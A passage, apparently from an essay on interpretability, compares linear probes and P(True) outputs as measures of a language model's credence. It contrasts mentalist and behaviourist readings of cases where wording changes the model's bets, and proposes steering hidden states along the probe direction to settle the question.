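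In that experiment, P(True) behaved more like a credence than the probe did. When the user simply asked the model to answer again, which provides no evidence, the probe's score still rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the answer was wrong and stayed wrong. The broader finding, that the probe followed whichever answer the model kept, did not hold on new questions for four other models, so it may be weak evidence about probes in general.

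The two views conflict most in the case that first made probes attractive, where the probe is steady and the outputs are not. Suppose a probe assigns a claim 0.9 under two wordings, but the model bets as if its credence were 0.9 under one and 0.4 under the other. On the mentalist view, the model may have a steady credence that it expresses inconsistently. On the behaviourist view, either the credence changed with the wording or the model has no single credence in the claim, and either way the probe's constant reading is an error.

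Researchers could narrow this disagreement by shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's bets change. If the bets changed in both wordings, the probe would be measuring something that guides behaviour, and the low bets in the second wording would look like a fault in how the model converts a credence into a decision. If the bets changed in only the first wording, there would be little reason on either view to call the probe's score for the second a credence.
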